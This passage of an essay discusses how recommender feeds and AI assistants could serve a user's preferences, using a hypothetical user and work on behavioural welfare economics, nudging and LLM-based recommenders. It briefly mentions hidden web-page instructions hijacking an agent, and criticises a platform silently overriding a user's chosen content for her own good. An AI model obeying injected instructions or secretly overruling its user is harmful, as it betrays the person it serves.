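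SuperHanna would have the same trouble with the Roman roads and the holiday pictures. She could remember every video she has ever seen and still have no reason to put one above the other. We can't safely assume that her slower, more deliberate thinking contains a complete ranking either. Infante and colleagues suggest that such thinking may mainly help when quick reactions run into difficulty. The earlier model, in which one deliberate system holds the person's real preferences, is therefore a simplification even for a thoughtful user.

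Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. A household that pays more for the same electricity has made one, because everybody agrees that paying less is better. The nearest equivalent in a feed is a click on a misleading title. If Hanna opens a video called "The Black Death explained" and finds an advertisement for vitamins, the platform can safely ignore that click.

Bernheim and Rangel (2009) had already proposed a form of behavioural welfare economics that claims less about people's underlying preferences. As Infante and colleagues describe it, the method separates a person's options from the conditions in which she chooses. It ranks one option above another only if her choices between them don't change with the conditions. If that leaves too many options unranked, it discards choices made when something impaired her ability to take in information or act on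 her decisions. Options stay unranked if her remaining choices between them still conflict. The table applies the method to invented choices by Hanna.

| Options | Sunday afternoon | After a late shift | Ranked higher, all choices | Ranked higher, without late shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman roads clip or a nine-hour compilation read by a synthetic voice | Clip | Clip | Clip | Clip |
| Black Death video or party quarrel | Video | Quarrel | Neither | Video |
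| Roman roads clip or holiday pictures | Whichever is on top | Whichever is on top | Neither | Neither |

One strength of the method is that it allows for questions with no answer. But the middle row depends on calling tiredness an impairment. After a long shift, Hanna may be unable to resist the quarrel, or she may sensibly want something undemanding. If she wrote her request in anger after a bad debate, that anger could also be called an impairment. We can't tell from her choices alone which of her states to trust.

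Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledge in *‘On the Econ within’*, their reply to Hausman, that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they criticised. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends a version of purification that doesn't assume an inner rational agent. It relies on structural rationality, which roughly means that a person's attitudes fit together, whatever reasoning produced them. Even if this defence succeeds, Hanna could make her attitudes fit together in more than one way. She could give up the quarrels or stop being ashamed of them.

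Infante and colleagues suggest that economists who want to keep their models could describe the work as "regularisation". They compare it to a study of unemployment that has to record one home address for everyone, although some people have two homes and others have none. The researchers needn't claim that the address they record is where such a person truly lives. A language profile such as "Hanna likes calm history videos" is useful in the same way. It gives the recommender something to work from, and Hanna can correct it when it leads to bad recommendations.

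### What a good assistant would do

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that preferences are the wrong target for a general-purpose assistant. Trying to satisfy them can work for a limited task such as buying groceries, where people usually know how to trade quality against cost. But a person's preferences change over several years, and sometimes the new ones are no better informed than the old. They propose that an assistant should instead meet the standards of its role, as people expect of a human assistant.

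In their account, a good assistant doesn't claim to be certain what someone wants or apply a preference in situations where it may not fit. When two options are hard to compare, it helps the person understand them and leaves the choice to her. It respects her values, which may sometimes take priority over an immediate request, and lets those values change without manipulating them. It also considers other people's interests.

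Such an assistant would handle "less politics" fairly well by removing the quarrels, keeping the polling date and asking Hanna about the rest. It wouldn't conclude from one skipped documentary on Wednesday night that she had changed her mind, or search for a true preference about Roman roads and holiday pictures.

The standard gives less guidance when Hanna opens a quarrel at midnight. A good assistant might say nothing, or might mention her request once. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that everyone affected should negotiate these standards, but a platform that earns money from viewing time and a user who wants to go to bed may not agree easily. Still, the standard allows some criticism that preference matching doesn't. For example, a platform shouldn't mislead Hanna about what it has filtered out, even if she has never formed a view on it.

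### A recommender that works for the user

The conflict would be smaller if the recommender didn't belong to the platform. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents* (Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues, 2024) makes a moral case for recommenders that search the web on a person's behalf and choose what to show her. *Frontier AI Ethics* (2024) calls similar systems "Attention Guardians" and suggests they could learn people's values through conversation.

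Lazar and colleagues object that current recommenders depend on mass surveillance, concentrate power in the largest platforms because those have the most behavioural data, infer too much from behaviour, and weaken people's control over their own attention. A language model can judge a post by reading it, without anyone first recording how millions of others reacted, so in principle Hanna could use a recommender from a small company or run one herself. She could ask it why it had chosen a video, edit its description of her wishes, or overrule it.

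The arguments about surveillance and power still hold if Hanna has no true preference. She can reasonably object to a company recording her every pause, whatever she wants to watch. The argument about behaviour is easier to challenge. Lazar and colleagues want recommenders to serve considered preferences, meaning the choices people would make with adequate information, more options and enough self-control. This is close to the definition that Infante and colleagues criticise, and SuperReasoner could have all three and still take whatever is at the front. The proposal doesn't need this definition, though, if the agent works from wishes that Hanna has seen and can edit.

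Lazar and colleagues have not tested such a system against ordinary feeds, and they say that only building and evaluating full systems can settle the objections. They see no easy solution to the effort it would require from users. Hidden instructions on a web page could hijack the agent, which would hold a detailed description of Hanna. The agent could also give a technology company a new way to control what she sees, so the important question is whether she controls it.

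### Giving people what they haven't asked for

Serving a reflective preference that someone hasn't voiced is open to the objection that it is paternalistic. Suppose Hanna never wrote a request. Her platform predicts, from people like her, that she would be glad in the long run to see fewer quarrels, so it removes most of them without telling her. The prediction may well be right, but she is an adult who chose to watch those clips, and nobody gave the platform permission to change her feed for her own good. If she complains, the platform could even treat the complaint as another lapse from her reflective preference.

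Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who popularized "nudges", reply that some influence is unavoidable. In their cafeteria example, as Infante and colleagues report it, the director has to put something at the front of the counter, so she might as well arrange the food to make customers better off "as judged by themselves". A feed also has to put something first, and ranking by predicted clicks is no more neutral than ranking by predicted regret.

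This is a good answer to anyone who demands a feed with no influence, but it doesn't justify hiding the influence. Hausman and the philosopher Brynn Welch, whose argument Infante and colleagues discuss, contrast nudging with rational persuasion, which leaves a person in control of her evaluations. If a platform tells Hanna, "You've watched forty party quarrels this week. Would you like fewer?", she can state a preference she hadn't voiced. That is closer to persuasion than silently moving the quarrels down her feed.

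Another reply is that a user can inspect the change, refuse it and undo it. A list of what the platform removed would let Hanna notice the missing school debate. But an explanation from a language model may not describe how the system made its choice, as Lazar and colleagues acknowledge. And if Hanna never presses "undo", she may approve of the change, or she may not know about it.

The undo button again raises the question of whether to follow what Hanna wants now or what she wanted earlier. Suppose she presses it at midnight to get the quarrels back. If the platform ignores her because she is tired, she can't really undo anything. If it always obeys, she may undo the change on the same impulse it was meant to resist. One solution is to let her decide beforehand, for example by asking the platform on Sunday to wait until morning before restoring quarrels. The delay would then be her own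 rule, though she should still be able to cancel it later.

The reply therefore works best for small changes that the user can see and easily reverse, and badly for exclusions the user isn't told about. Forethought hopes that AI tools will help people make choices they endorse, and it calls closely related tools that constrain or manipulate people "fallen angels". A well-intentioned platform's tool could fall into this category just because the platform didn't tell users what it had done. When the platform can ask Hanna, it should use its prediction about her reflective preference to offer her a change rather than make the change on her behalf.

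### What "faithful" can still mean

A feed can be faithful to Hanna's request even if her preference wasn't complete before she wrote it. One workable definition of "faithful" is that she stands by the feed after seeing it and the alternatives. Suppose that two weeks after her request, the platform shows her summaries of four possible feeds for the past week, including the main things each would have left out. The shares of history videos in this example are invented.

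| Feed | Hanna's judgement |
|---|---|
| Her old feed, with its quarrels | No, this is what she was trying to get away from |
| No politics at all | No, it leaves out the debate about the school |
| No quarrels, election news, 20% history | Yes |
| No quarrels, election news, 30% history | Yes |

She accepts both of the last two feeds and has no settled view about which is better, so the platform can choose either and be faithful to her request. The old feed and the one without the school debate are still wrong.

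Her approval means little if the alternatives are all worse than what she could have had, if the platform hides what each one leaves out, or if the system has made her easier to please over several months. She should also judge more than once, including after a late shift, because she uses the feed on those evenings too.

As in the mug experiment, Hanna may prefer whichever feed she already has because giving it up feels like a loss. To check, the platform could start some people with 20% history and others with 30%, then offer each group the other version. If most people keep what they started with, there is probably little left to discover about which share they prefer. The platform can then let each user choose without claiming to know which share she really wants.

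Infante and colleagues mention a more radical option, Sugden's "opportunity criterion", a way to respect people's choices without referring to any preferences behind them. They add that people who know their choices vary with the circumstances might still want others to respect those choices. For a feed, this would mean keeping good alternatives within reach and letting Hanna choose them. This approach suits her poorly on evenings when she is tired and one more tempting video can leave her worse off, but it would stop a platform from overruling her by appealing to a "true self" that nobody has observed.

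When a request concerns a painful subject, the feed should be judged by whether it follows the request as worded, not by comparing alternatives. The woman who asked not to see babies should not be shown them unless she changes her request.
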